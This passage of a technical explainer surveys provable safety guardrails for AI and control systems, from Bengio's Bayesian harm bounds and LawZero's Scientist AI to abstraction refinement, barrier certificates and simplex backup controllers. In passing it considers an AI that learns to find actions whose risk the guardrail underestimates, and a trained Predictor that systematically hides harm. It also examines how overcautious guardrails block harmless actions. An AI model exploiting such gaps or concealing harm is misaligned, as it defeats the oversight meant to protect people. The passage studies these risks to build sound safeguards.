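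The proof gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024 (about 0.001), which is close to the values at which the guardrail blocks almost everything. The guardrail is this cautious partly because the episodes are short. A hypothesis that is wrong about a single feature predicts different rewards for only about half the arms. If the agent pulled arms at random, it would need about 40 pulls on average to push such a hypothesis below a cutoff of 0.00005, but an episode has only 25.

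With a higher cutoff, the bound still held more often than the proof requires, but it tended to fail where it mattered most. In a separate test without explosions, Bengio and colleagues found that when α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true probability of harm was 0.5. The bound held often overall because the guardrail overestimated the risk of safer arms.

### Learning from a mentor

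Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first on their list of open problems. Some hypotheses fit any amount of data and still predict that a harmless action is dangerous. Suppose nobody has ever pulled a certain lever, and a false hypothesis matches the true one except that it predicts the lever will cause an explosion. Only pulling the lever can distinguish the two, so the ratio between their posteriors stays fixed until someone does. If the false hypothesis is a thousandth as probable as the true one, it stays above a cutoff of 0.00005, and the guardrail never lets the AI pull the lever. The slot machine has no such hypotheses because its arms share features, so each pull gives information about other arms.

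As a remedy, they suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's (2020) *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent in that paper ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and takes the top ones until they cover a share β of the total. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models. Sometimes it defers to the mentor, a person or a program known to be safe, and lets it choose the next action. The agent is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward than the agent's own cautious plan, and it always defers when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

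Their main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided a computer can recognize it reasonably quickly. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (cq),

where q is again the prior of the true model. The number c compares that prior with the prior of a "twin" model, which is identical except that all rewards are zero forever once E happens. The proof has four steps:

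1. Until E happens, the twin predicts the data exactly as well as the true model, so its posterior is always c times that of the true model.
2. By the supermartingale argument, the posterior of the true model is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, so the twin's is too.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is therefore always among the models that the agent considers.
4. According to the twin, any plan that causes E immediately is worth nothing. The agent picks another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

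The designers don't need to know what E is. If the mentor would never cause E, the agent probably won't either, even if E is a catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

The twin is like the false hypothesis about the lever, so the agent is safe for the same reason that the guardrail is overcautious. The mentor can test the twin by pulling the lever. If rewards continue, the twin's prediction was false and its probability drops to zero.

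Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward of the other, the agent eventually chooses the better one more than half the time. The guarantee is therefore not vacuous as long as the mentor does something useful.

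But if q and c are both 1/1,024, using this remedy to limit the probability of failure to 5% requires models that cover 99.999995% of the total probability. If the mentor acts alone at first, the posterior of the true model could be close to 1 when the agent takes over, and covering 99.995% would then be enough. Nobody could compute such an agent for a rich set of models, though Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will preserve its behaviour.

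The performance results also don't establish how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that limits on total lost reward are impossible in general, because the world may contain traps that an agent can't escape.

The theorem also does not distinguish good events from bad ones. A sufficiently cautious agent avoids being the first to cure a disease as well as the first to cause a pandemic, and it probably never takes an action the mentor would never take. This would seriously limit an AI meant to make discoveries.

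### What the guarantees assume

All these results assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong without it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 90% or 10% of the time. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 9, so the posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one to near-certainty in the other, forever. Suppose also that heads means harm. With two equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, a cutoff of 0.02 should be safe. But whenever there have been two more tails than heads, the posterior of the 90% hypothesis is only 0.012. The guardrail then drops that hypothesis and bounds the probability of harm at 0.1, when it is really 0.5.

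When the data come from an unchanging source, the posterior usually settles on whichever available hypothesis predicts them best. This convergence doesn't restore the guarantee, because the hypothesis that best predicts ordinary conditions may be wrong about disasters.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) defend realizability in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by allowing hypotheses of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, with higher priors for shorter ones. Every known scientific theory should then be among them. But if the prior halves with each extra bit of length, a true hypothesis 1,000 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the cutoff α has to be even smaller. Dropping an equally long rival then takes about 14,000 observations in the earlier example, instead of 200. Developers also don't know how long the true hypothesis is, so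 they have to guess an α low enough for the guarantee to hold, and guessing too low makes the guardrail more cautious than it needs to be.

The hypotheses also have to be *countable*, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Computer programs are countable, but a pump's possible failure rates are not if the rate can be any real number. Each exact rate then usually has a prior of zero, which makes δq zero and the bound meaningless. Developers could use a finite grid of rates, but the true rate would probably lie between two grid points.

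In the experiment, a computer could calculate all 1,024 posteriors exactly, but a realistic guardrail would have to estimate them with a neural network. One of the paper's authors expected readers to object that getting such a "Bayesian oracle" is the hard part, and agreed. Finding the hypotheses above the cutoff is even harder than estimating the posteriors.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is hopeful that the bounds could improve as AI systems grow, because more computing power brings such estimates closer to the true posterior. But computing power can't make up for missing data. If the true posterior still gives some weight to the hypothesis about the untested lever, a better estimate will too.

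An AI that proposes actions could also learn to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates, which would make estimation errors dangerous rather than random. In *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, a talk for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, Bengio asked whether training itself could also make the network underestimate harm.

Finally, developers don't have to define harm formally, but they do need data that carry information about it, so someone has to record harm correctly. Suppose an AI could unplug the thermometer in a battery. One hypothesis predicts when the cells overheat, and another predicts when the thermometer shows that they overheat. The two make identical predictions until the thermometer first fails, and then the data favour the second. With a low enough cutoff, the guardrail very probably keeps both until then. If the first hypothesis also counts tampering as harm,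 this extra caution is useful because the guardrail can block the AI's first attempt to unplug the thermometer.

### LawZero's guardrail

Bengio now helps lead LawZero, a research organisation developing a system called Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing AI models. The system's main component is a Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. It learns from data that separate established facts from things people have merely said.

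LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing that answer, the system uses the Predictor again to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. If the estimate is 30%, the system withholds the answer.

This guardrail uses the Predictor's estimate of the average over all hypotheses instead of looking for the most cautious plausible one, so a correct minority can again be outvoted, as on the committee. At strict tolerances, however, averaging is also cautious. If θ is 1 in 10,000, a hypothesis that predicts harm with probability 0.5 can block an action until its posterior falls below 1 in 5,000. A cutoff of 0.00005 drops the same hypothesis at about 1 in 20,000. In the earlier example, averaging needs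 about 170 observations and the cutoff needs about 200. Averaging can also be stricter than the cutoff, because a thousand alarming hypotheses may each be too improbable to pass the cutoff but together raise the average above θ.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues measure the added risk in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. With a limit of 0.1, the guardrail lets an answer raise the risk from 50% to 52%, but not from 1 in a million to 2 in a million. The second answer is far less dangerous, so such a limit could make the guardrail very cautious about rare harms. The paper partly avoids this problem by treating any probability below a certain floor as equal to it. If the floor is 1 in 10,000, the second answer passes.

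Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 100 answers adds 0.09 to the log-odds and the effects add up, a risk of 1 in a million becomes about 1 in 120. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers as one possible solution. They also assume that giving no answer is safe, and say that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis.

Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor which systematically hides harm. It says that

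probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because a dangerous Predictor has to make many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

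They don't rely on independence, though, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R in practice. If R were 1 in 1,000 and C were 1,000, the bound would be 1. They also argue that nothing in training should make C large, because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, but they haven't measured this. The theorem defines harm under the exact posterior rather than in the real world, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognize a hazard.

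A more general criticism applies to any guardrail meant to be perfect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers rules that no algorithm can check correctly for every output. For a language model that can produce any finite text, a guardrail that blocks every output forbidden by such a rule must also block infinitely many permissible ones. This result doesn't apply to Bengio's guardrails, which tolerate a small probability of harm. It also doesn't show how often a guardrail would block something useful, since the infinitely many blocked outputs might all be texts that nobody would want.

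## Refining the model where its bounds are too loose

When a gatekeeper blocks a safe action, the reason is often a danger that exists only in its model. *Refinement* makes the model more precise while keeping it sound. It takes the least work when it adds detail only where a proof has failed.

### Letting failed proofs choose the detail

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated this for hardware designs. Their program starts with a coarse model that lumps many states of the real design together, then repeats a loop:

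1. Try to prove the specification in the coarse model. If this works, the real design meets it too, because the coarse model allows everything the design can do.
2. If the proof fails, take the counterexample, a path through the coarse model that breaks the specification.
3. Check whether the real design can follow that path. If it can, report an error in the design.
4. If it can't, the counterexample is *spurious*. Split the group of states where the path breaks down, and go back to step 1.

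In a small example of theirs, a design has 12 states in four groups: 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. Suppose the last group is forbidden. The coarse model contains a path through all four groups, so the proof fails. The program then checks this path against the real states. In the third group, the design can reach only state 9, which doesn't lead to the fourth group. State 7 does, but the design never reaches it. The coarse model contains the path only because it puts 7 and 9 in the same group. Separating them removes the path and leaves the rest of the model as coarse as before.

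State 8 could go with either of them. When there are many such states, finding the split that creates the fewest groups is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues use a fast heuristic. Programs that check software often choose the split by *Craig interpolation*, which takes the proof that a path is impossible and extracts a fact that explains why, such as "x is positive here". As *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes, paths of other lengths may still lead to the error, so the loop may have to run many times.

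The loop always ends for a finite design, at the latest when every group contains a single state, but it can end much sooner. Two other model checkers had failed on a Fujitsu multimedia chip with about 500 one-bit memory cells. Clarke and colleagues' program simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined the model three times, and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

### One curve in ten pieces

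The same idea works for continuous quantities. For x between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) is never more than 0.25. Because of the dependency problem, interval arithmetic multiplies 1 by 1 and gives a bound of 1. On a piece of the range from a to b, its bound is b(1 − a), which gets tighter as the piece gets narrower. With k equal pieces, where k is even, the worst ones are next to 0.5, and their bound is

(1/2 + 1/k) × 1/2 = 0.25 + 1/(2k).

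Proving that x(1 − x) is at most 0.3 therefore takes 10 equal pieces.

Most of those pieces are narrower than they need to be. A single piece from 0 to 0.3 has a bound of 0.3, and six pieces of the right widths cover the whole range. The saving grows as the target gets stricter. Proving "at most 0.251" takes 500 equal pieces but only 48 well-chosen ones. A program can find suitable widths by repeatedly halving only the pieces that fail. For the target of 0.3, this produces eight pieces, while halving every piece each time would produce 16.

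Where to split matters much more when there are more variables. Dividing each of six variables into ten pieces gives a million boxes, but if the bound is loose along only two of them, splitting just those two gives 100 boxes, which may be enough.

Sometimes a better formula makes splitting unnecessary. Rewriting x(1 − x) as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)² leaves only one x, so interval arithmetic gives the exact upper bound, 0.25, in one step.

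### Branch and bound

Neural network verifiers use a version of this called *branch and bound*. They calculate a bound for the whole problem and, if it is too loose, divide the problem into cases. They set aside each case whose bound is good enough and keep dividing the rest.

The cases can be parts of the input range or states of a neuron. For example, a network might add the outputs of two neurons, one with input x and the other with input −x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron outputs its input, or zero if the input is negative. Each can output at most 1, so adding their separate maximums gives an upper bound of 2. If the range is split at x = 0, one neuron outputs zero in each case, so the bound falls to 1, which is the true maximum.

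If fifty neurons could each be in either of two states, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so a verifier has to pick the neurons that affect the bound most. It may still run out of time, as α,β-CROWN sometimes did in the 2026 competition.

For moving systems, a program also has to decide when to split. The method of Harapanahalli and colleagues follows a box of states for a fraction of the time until the next command and estimates how wide the box will become. If the estimate is above a chosen limit, the program goes back and divides the box. It therefore spends its effort at the places and times where the bounds grow fastest. The researchers tested it on a simulated vehicle with four variables:

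| Splitting | Depth to which the program bounds the network again | Time | Volume of the final box |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 1 | 1.85 s | 1.99 |
| Where the box widens | 1 | 1.58 s | 1.69 |
| All at the start | 2 | 4.27 s | 0.80 |
| Where the box widens | 2 | 3.33 s | 0.79 |

Choosing where to split saved 15–22% of the time. Recomputing the network's bounds in the smaller boxes improved accuracy more. It halved the volume but took about twice as long. On a simpler two-variable benchmark, the method was 33% more accurate than the best earlier splitting methods and took a quarter of the time. Rober and colleagues, who work backwards from the obstacle, also found that guided splitting tightens bounds faster than uniform splitting.

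Larger networks work against these gains, because a network that performs better can be harder to approve. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) compares motion planners of different sizes. The larger networks imitated expert data better and had smaller true reachable sets, but the verifier computed bigger sets for them. For one planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit although the simulated paths stayed close together.

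The problem is worse when the world model is also a neural network. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains a controller to be provably safe for one step, then two, and so on. It stores the states that came close to being unsafe so that later training doesn't undo earlier proofs. When the verifier has to split, it starts with the variables that appear in the safety limits, which are usually few.

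### When a finer model gives a worse bound

Many probabilistic world models are *interval Markov models*. They divide the possible states into cells and give a range for the probability of moving from one cell to another.

In one such model, described in *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations* (2024), splitting every cell doubles the number of states each round. Splitting only the cells that affect the result gives the same convergence without this growth. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) gives one way to find these cells. The method sorts cells into those that meet the specification, those that break it and those that are undecided. It then scores cells by how much the final range would narrow if their outcomes were known exactly, splits those with the highest scores, and stops when the undecided cells take up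 little enough space.

But smaller cells don't always give tighter bounds. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) has an example with two random delays, x between 3 and 4 seconds and y between 0 and 4. The true probability that x ends first is 1/8. If the model cuts y's range at 2, the upper bound is 1/2, because any y in the upper half might be longer than x. If it cuts the range at 1 and 3 instead, the bound rises to 3/4, because the piece from 1 to 3 touches x's range at 3 and is counted along with the piece from 3 to 4. The paper suggests that keeping every old cut when adding new ones might prevent this.

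Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, identify a more serious problem. In a simple example, a robot is equally likely to move to any of 100 cells in a row, and a block of 25 cells is unsafe, so the true probability of harm is 0.25. The verifier divides the possible disturbances into 100 groups, each with a 1% probability. The robot's exact position within its current cell is unknown, so for each group the verifier can only narrow the robot's next position to a stretch of four cells.

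An interval model keeps only a range for each cell. Any cell might receive four of the shares or none, so its probability is between 0 and 0.04. In the worst case, the 25 unsafe cells receive 0.04 each, so the bound on harm is 1. Making the cells a tenth of the size doesn't help, because there are then 250 unsafe cells with up to 0.004 each, and the bound is still 1.

A *set-valued* model also records which four cells each share can reach. Only 28 shares can reach the unsafe block, so the bound is 0.28. With 1,000 cells, it falls to 0.253. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for a broad class of known systems, the bounds from set-valued models built this way converge to the true probability as the cells shrink. Interval models built from the same reachable sets have no such guarantee, although some other ways of building them give bounds that do converge, for instance when the dynamics are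 linear and the noise is Gaussian. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) also finds that set-valued models give tighter guarantees.

Loops in the model can also stop a bound from tightening, because the bound for a state that can lead back to itself depends partly on its own previous value. The program in *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (2026) therefore checks whether its bounds have converged. If they have stalled, it reports the current range, which is still sound. A gatekeeper can use that range safely, though it may have to block the action.

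### Looseness that computing cannot remove

Step 3 of the loop tests a counterexample on the real design, which is possible for a chip but not for a street, which has no complete design to test on. If nobody knows how often a new pump fails, no calculation can show that the failure rate a model assumes for it is too high.

| What keeps the bound high | Example | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| A coarse calculation | Bounding x(1 − x) by 1 | More pieces, a better formula or more computing |
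| Unknown facts | The failure rate of a new pump | Measurements |
| Chance or free choice | A die, or a pedestrian who may step into the road | A different action or different surroundings |

Refining the model can't reduce risk that comes from pure chance. If a plan fails whenever a fair die shows six, its risk is 1/6, and a bound of 1/6 isn't loose. Changing the environment can still reduce such risk, for example by putting a fence along the road to keep pedestrians off it.

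Developers can find out which kind of problem they have by shrinking the cells. If the bound keeps falling, more computation will help. If it levels off, they can replace each assumption in turn with a best guess and see how far the bound drops. A bound based on a guess is not a guarantee, but the size of the drop shows which measurement would matter.

Suppose a drone crashes if its motor fails, or if it meets a strong gust and loses control. The tolerated crash probability is 0.002 per flight, and the sound upper bound on it is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.011.

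| Assumption | Proven upper limit | Best guess | Bound if the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strong gust | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Chance of losing control in a gust | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |
| Chance of motor failure | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |

The chance of losing control matters most. Better weather records could cut the bound by almost three-quarters, to 0.003, but on their own they would not get the request past this gatekeeper, because 0.003 is still above the tolerance. In the heat-wave example, records that lowered one upper limit from 0.05 to 0.04 would have been enough to get the request approved.

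The operator can test the drone in a wind tunnel. If it stays in control through 60 gusts, the operator can say with 95% confidence that it loses control in fewer than 5% of gusts. The bound then falls to 0.002 and the gatekeeper approves the flight. If the drone actually loses control in 2% of gusts, it has a 30% chance of getting through all 60. If approval is worth $100,000, the test is then worth up to about $30,000. The drone would be more likely to pass a longer test that allowed a few failures.

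A modeller who already knows more about a system can prove more from the same amount of data. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) build interval models from observed movements of systems with unknown dynamics. Their bounds must allow for both the limited data and the differences between states in the same cell. They assume that random noise affects each variable independently, so they can estimate each variable's probabilities separately. With four variables and ten cells for each, this means estimating 40 probabilities for each starting cell and action instead of 10,000.

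In tests on systems such as a pendulum and a simple robot, this raised the proven probability of success by up to 25 percentage points over a leading method that used the same data, and took up to 23 times less memory. But the guarantee could be false if something violates the assumption, such as a gust that pushes a drone sideways and downwards at once.

Knowing the equations of motion helps in a similar way. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses known linear equations to determine which moves are possible, so the data are needed only to estimate how likely each move is. If the modeller knows only a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to the next, the model may have to include moves that never appear in the data.

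### Learning about actions that nobody has proved safe

An operator can test gusts in a wind tunnel without risking a flight. But sometimes the only way to get the missing data is to take the action the gatekeeper rejects, as with the untested lever that blocked the Bayesian guardrail. *Safe exploration* avoids this problem by taking actions that are already provably safe and using the results to prove that slightly different actions are safe too.

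For example, engineers may not know how hot a battery gets at high power. At 10 kilowatts its cells peak at 40 degrees, and the temperature limit is 60. If they can prove from physics that each extra kilowatt adds at most 4 degrees, then 15 kilowatts is safe. They try it and measure only 45 degrees. This leaves 15 degrees to spare, so they can go up to 18.75 kilowatts. They can then repeat this with each new measurement. If each kilowatt really adds 1 degree, the true power limit is 30 kilowatts. After 11 such tests they are within 1 kilowatt of it, and they could prove each test was safe before running it.

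Methods of this kind usually offer two guarantees. With probability at least 1 − δ, no test in the whole series breaks the limit, even with noisy measurements. Given enough tests, the method also comes as close as the measurements allow to every setting that a chain of safe steps can reach.

The method can't reach safe power levels that lie beyond unsafe ones. If a second cooling pump switched on at 35 kilowatts and made higher power safe again, the engineers would never find out with this method. The first guarantee fails if the limit of 4 degrees per kilowatt is wrong, for instance because the cells suddenly overheat at 20 kilowatts.

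When the dynamics are more complicated, engineers often use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function and gives a margin of error, which shrinks near the data. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes work that uses this method to learn the unknown part of a system and then designs a safety controller with a stated level of confidence. Nazeri and colleagues caution that such margins rest on assumptions about the unknown function, and that valid margins are hard to get when the method's own settings are also unknown.

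Some guarantees cover only the finished controller, so they don't rule out damage during learning. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers learning as well. It builds readable equations from data gathered before and during operation and produces computer-checked proofs that the resulting controllers are safe under those equations.

Without such proofs, a learned safety system can be much less reliable than it looks. The study of motion planners tested a neural network that overrides commands it classifies as unsafe. Only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe, because training had enforced the safety conditions only at sampled states.

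Safe exploration also needs a way to measure how similar two actions are. Battery charging rates can be compared in kilowatts, but no comparable measure exists for emails or computer code. Changing one word can reverse the meaning, so a harmless test proves little about the next email or program. Developers can test code on an isolated copy of a system, but then they have to show that the copy behaves like the original.

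### AI systems that write the models

Writing and refining formal models by hand is slow, so developers have begun using AI to do it. *NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simplify processor designs of up to 17,000 lines before running a model checker on them.

The language model looks for parts of the design that don't matter to the property being proved. To check that a processor adds correctly, for example, it can replace the result of a subtraction with an unknown value. A logic solver then checks that the new statement allows everything the old one did, and rejects it if not. If the simplified design produces a spurious counterexample, the system restores the original statements that caused it.

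About 95% of the rewritten statements passed the soundness check. With the simplified designs, the model checker AVR averaged 335 seconds per proof instead of 607. A faster checker, RIC3, improved only from 18.7 seconds to 16.9. In a set of harder cases, the system averaged fewer than two rounds of refinement.

Yan and colleagues also tried the language model without its detailed instructions and examples. The share of sound statements rose slightly, to 96%, but the number of statements it simplified fell from an average of 236 to about 4, because it mostly copied the original. Developers who compared the two versions only on soundness would have preferred this one.

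The language model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Stronger AI would probably suggest better simplifications, and the solver would still check every change.

That check is possible because the original design is a formal object. A solver can prove that a simplified model of a hospital allows everything a more detailed model does, but it can't compare either model with the hospital itself. If an AI tightens a bound by leaving out something that can really happen, such as a nurse unplugging a monitor to charge a phone, the solver will catch the omission only if the more detailed model includes that event.

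## Invariants, short horizons and backup controllers

A verifier can sometimes prove that a system will stay safe for years, without predicting where it will be in a minute, by showing that the system can't cross a certain boundary.

### A level that the system cannot cross

A set of states is *invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves. If an invariant set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe forever. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that proves this. It has to meet three conditions:

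1. B is below 0 in every starting state.
2. B is 0 or more in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B equals 0, it is falling, whatever else the model allows to happen.

B cannot reach 0 from below, because it would not be falling when it got there, and the third condition rules that out. So B stays below 0, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose charging heats a battery's cells by up to 2.5 degrees a minute. Each minute, the pump cools them by a tenth of the difference between their temperature T and the room's 20 degrees. The cells start between 20 and 40 degrees and must stay below 60. The function B = T − 50 is negative at every starting temperature and zero at 50 degrees. At 50 degrees the pump removes 3 degrees a minute, more than charging can add, so B is falling. The cells therefore never reach 50 degrees, however long the battery runs and however the charging power varies.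 If a calculation in one-minute steps bounded the heating and cooling separately, its upper bound on the temperature would pass 60 degrees in the seventh minute.

If charging could add 5 degrees a minute, the cells might approach 70 degrees. No barrier certificate would then exist, and the gatekeeper would be right to refuse.

With more variables, finding the function is the hard part. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses algebraic optimization to find certificates for voltage controllers in small electricity grids. Its certificates for grids with one, two and three power sources are polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms. It also describes training a neural network as a candidate and then checking it against the conditions. A search may fail even though the system is safe, which leaves the gatekeeper without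 a certificate. As with proofs, an untrusted AI can search for the function and a trusted program can check it. The 2026 plan for Dalrymple's programme relies on this division of labour.

### Barriers for systems with chance

When the model includes random events, there may be no level that the system is certain to stay below. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas extended barrier certificates to such systems in 2007. The certificate is now a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. That makes V a supermartingale, like the share price in Bengio and colleagues' argument, so

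probability of ever reaching an unsafe state ≤ V(starting state).

If V can rise on average by up to c per step, the bound for n steps is V(starting state) + nc.

Suppose the cells' temperature goes up one degree each minute with probability 1/3 and otherwise goes down one degree, but never below 20. Let V = 2^(T − 60), which is 1 at the limit. Above 20 degrees, the average of V after one step is (1/3)(2V) + (2/3)(V/2) = V. At 20 degrees, the average exceeds V by only about 3 × 10⁻¹³. From a start at 46 degrees, V is 2⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384. A year of one-minute steps adds less than 2 in 10 million to this, so the guarantee for a year is almost as strong as for an afternoon.

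The bound stays low because cells that warm up by chance tend to cool down again. A certificate can't keep the bound low when each hour adds new risk. If every pump failure counts as harm, V rises by 1 in 50,000 with each hour of charging, and the bound for a year of five charges a day is about 3.6%, as before.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

It may be impossible to find a certificate for a large neural network that controls a machine. The *simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues described in the 1990s, avoids this problem by adding a second controller that is simple enough to verify. A state is *recoverable* if this backup could take over from that state and keep the system safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that this definition accounts for inertia. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall five metres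 away is still undamaged, but its state is not recoverable.

At every step, a decision module applies this rule:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The module works out which states the command could lead to before the next decision.
3. If all of them are safe and the system is sure to end the step in a recoverable state, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over.
4. Once the system is comfortably inside the recoverable region, the untrusted controller gets control back.

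A system that starts in a recoverable state stays recoverable, because each approved command leads to another recoverable state. Engineers do the long-range proof once, for the backup controller, so the module only has to check one step ahead.

Damare and colleagues derive the switching rule from the barrier certificate. The module predicts the certificate's value one step ahead, allows for the largest possible prediction error, and switches if the system might cross the barrier. They tested this on simulated grids where a neural network kept the voltage within 3% of its target. In 100 ordinary runs on each of three grids, the backup never took over, and the network settled the voltage in about 30% less time than the backup would have. When they substituted a controller that kept pushing the voltage up, the module switched about three steps (nine milliseconds) before a violation. They also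 searched for inputs that would make the network break the limit and found 19. The backup prevented all 19 violations and usually returned control within 20 steps.

A drone in *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, needed its backup more often. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the backup took control 109 times, about once an hour, and the untrusted controller was in charge more than 96% of the time. One route took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, which could crash, 24 seconds with the backup alone, and 14 seconds with both. Combining them therefore recovered most of the speed lost by using the backup alone. The drone still crashed 34 times, each time because the computer didn't run the backup soon enough after the module had decided to switch.

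*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need a verified backup controller. Every command must come with a complete plan that ends in a permanently safe state. A module checks each plan and stores the last one that passed. If the next plan fails, the system follows the stored one. Ammann recommends this design for AI because it shortens the period over which anyone has to verify the AI's own behaviour.

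Mehmood and colleagues point out that a module which rejected every new plan would satisfy their safety theorem. So they prove a second theorem, giving conditions under which the untrusted controller keeps control at every step. One condition is that the backup planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, which real planners don't always do. In a simulation of four fighter jets on crossing courses, an existing collision-avoidance system kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. The new design let them pass 1,600 feet apart, close to the required 1,500, so it interfered much less with their routes.

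Real aircraft use the idea too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) classes the system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground as a simplex design. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues gradually blend the backup's commands with the pilot's instead of switching between them. They tested this on an F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, position and g-force, even though the pilot tried to break them.

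### Checking the model while the system runs

The decision module's predictions are only as accurate as its model. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. They sabotaged its steering and let the module switch to a verified backup. In 4,000 simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 0.98 metres of its path. With the same check, the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays.

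Looking 15 steps ahead kept the real robot within 0.69 metres in every test. But Jäger and colleagues chose that margin by trial, so experiments support it but it hasn't been proven. They suggest adding the missing effects to the verified model.

A *runtime monitor* checks for such errors during operation by comparing sensor readings with what the model allows, and triggers the backup when they disagree. In the battery model, cells at 40 degrees can warm by at most half a degree a minute. If the thermometer shows a rise of two degrees in a minute, the model is wrong and the monitor stops the charging with 18 degrees to spare. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to have monitors like this, and a backup with its own, more modest specification that relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

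Monitoring can make a guarantee much less cautious. The battery's yearly bound of 3.6% treats every pump failure as a disaster. Without the pump, the cells warm by at most 2.5 degrees a minute, so they take at least four minutes to go from 50 to 60 degrees. If a monitor stops the charging within that time in at least 999 of 1,000 failures, the bound for the year drops to about 1 in 27,000. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 for the whole year, the gatekeeper can then approve five charges a day instead of five a year. Engineers could support the figure of 999 in 1,000 with about 3,000 staged pump failures in which the cut-off always worked.

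A monitor is much worse at testing probabilities. If the model puts the pump's failure rate at once in 50,000 hours and the true rate is once in 5,000, the monitor detects nothing wrong until the pump fails. Noisy sensors also cause false alarms, each of which takes control away from the AI unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues estimated how sharply the path bends from nearby waypoints. Using only a few waypoints made the module react to noise, so they used more on the real robot, at the risk of underestimating sharp bends.

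Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI for a limited period. If the verifier hasn't approved it again by the end, the AI shuts down or goes into a safe mode. A short period is easier to verify, partly because each renewal can start from fresh measurements, before the bounds widen much. But Ammann notes that the next proof then has to be ready sooner. Renewal also doesn't stop small risks from adding up from one period to the next.

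### Actions with no way back

Backups and monitors need a known safe state and enough time to reach it. Mehmood and colleagues give as examples a car that pulls over, a drone that lands, and a group of aircraft that fly in separate circles until a person can help. Operators can shut down a nuclear reactor, but it still needs cooling afterwards.

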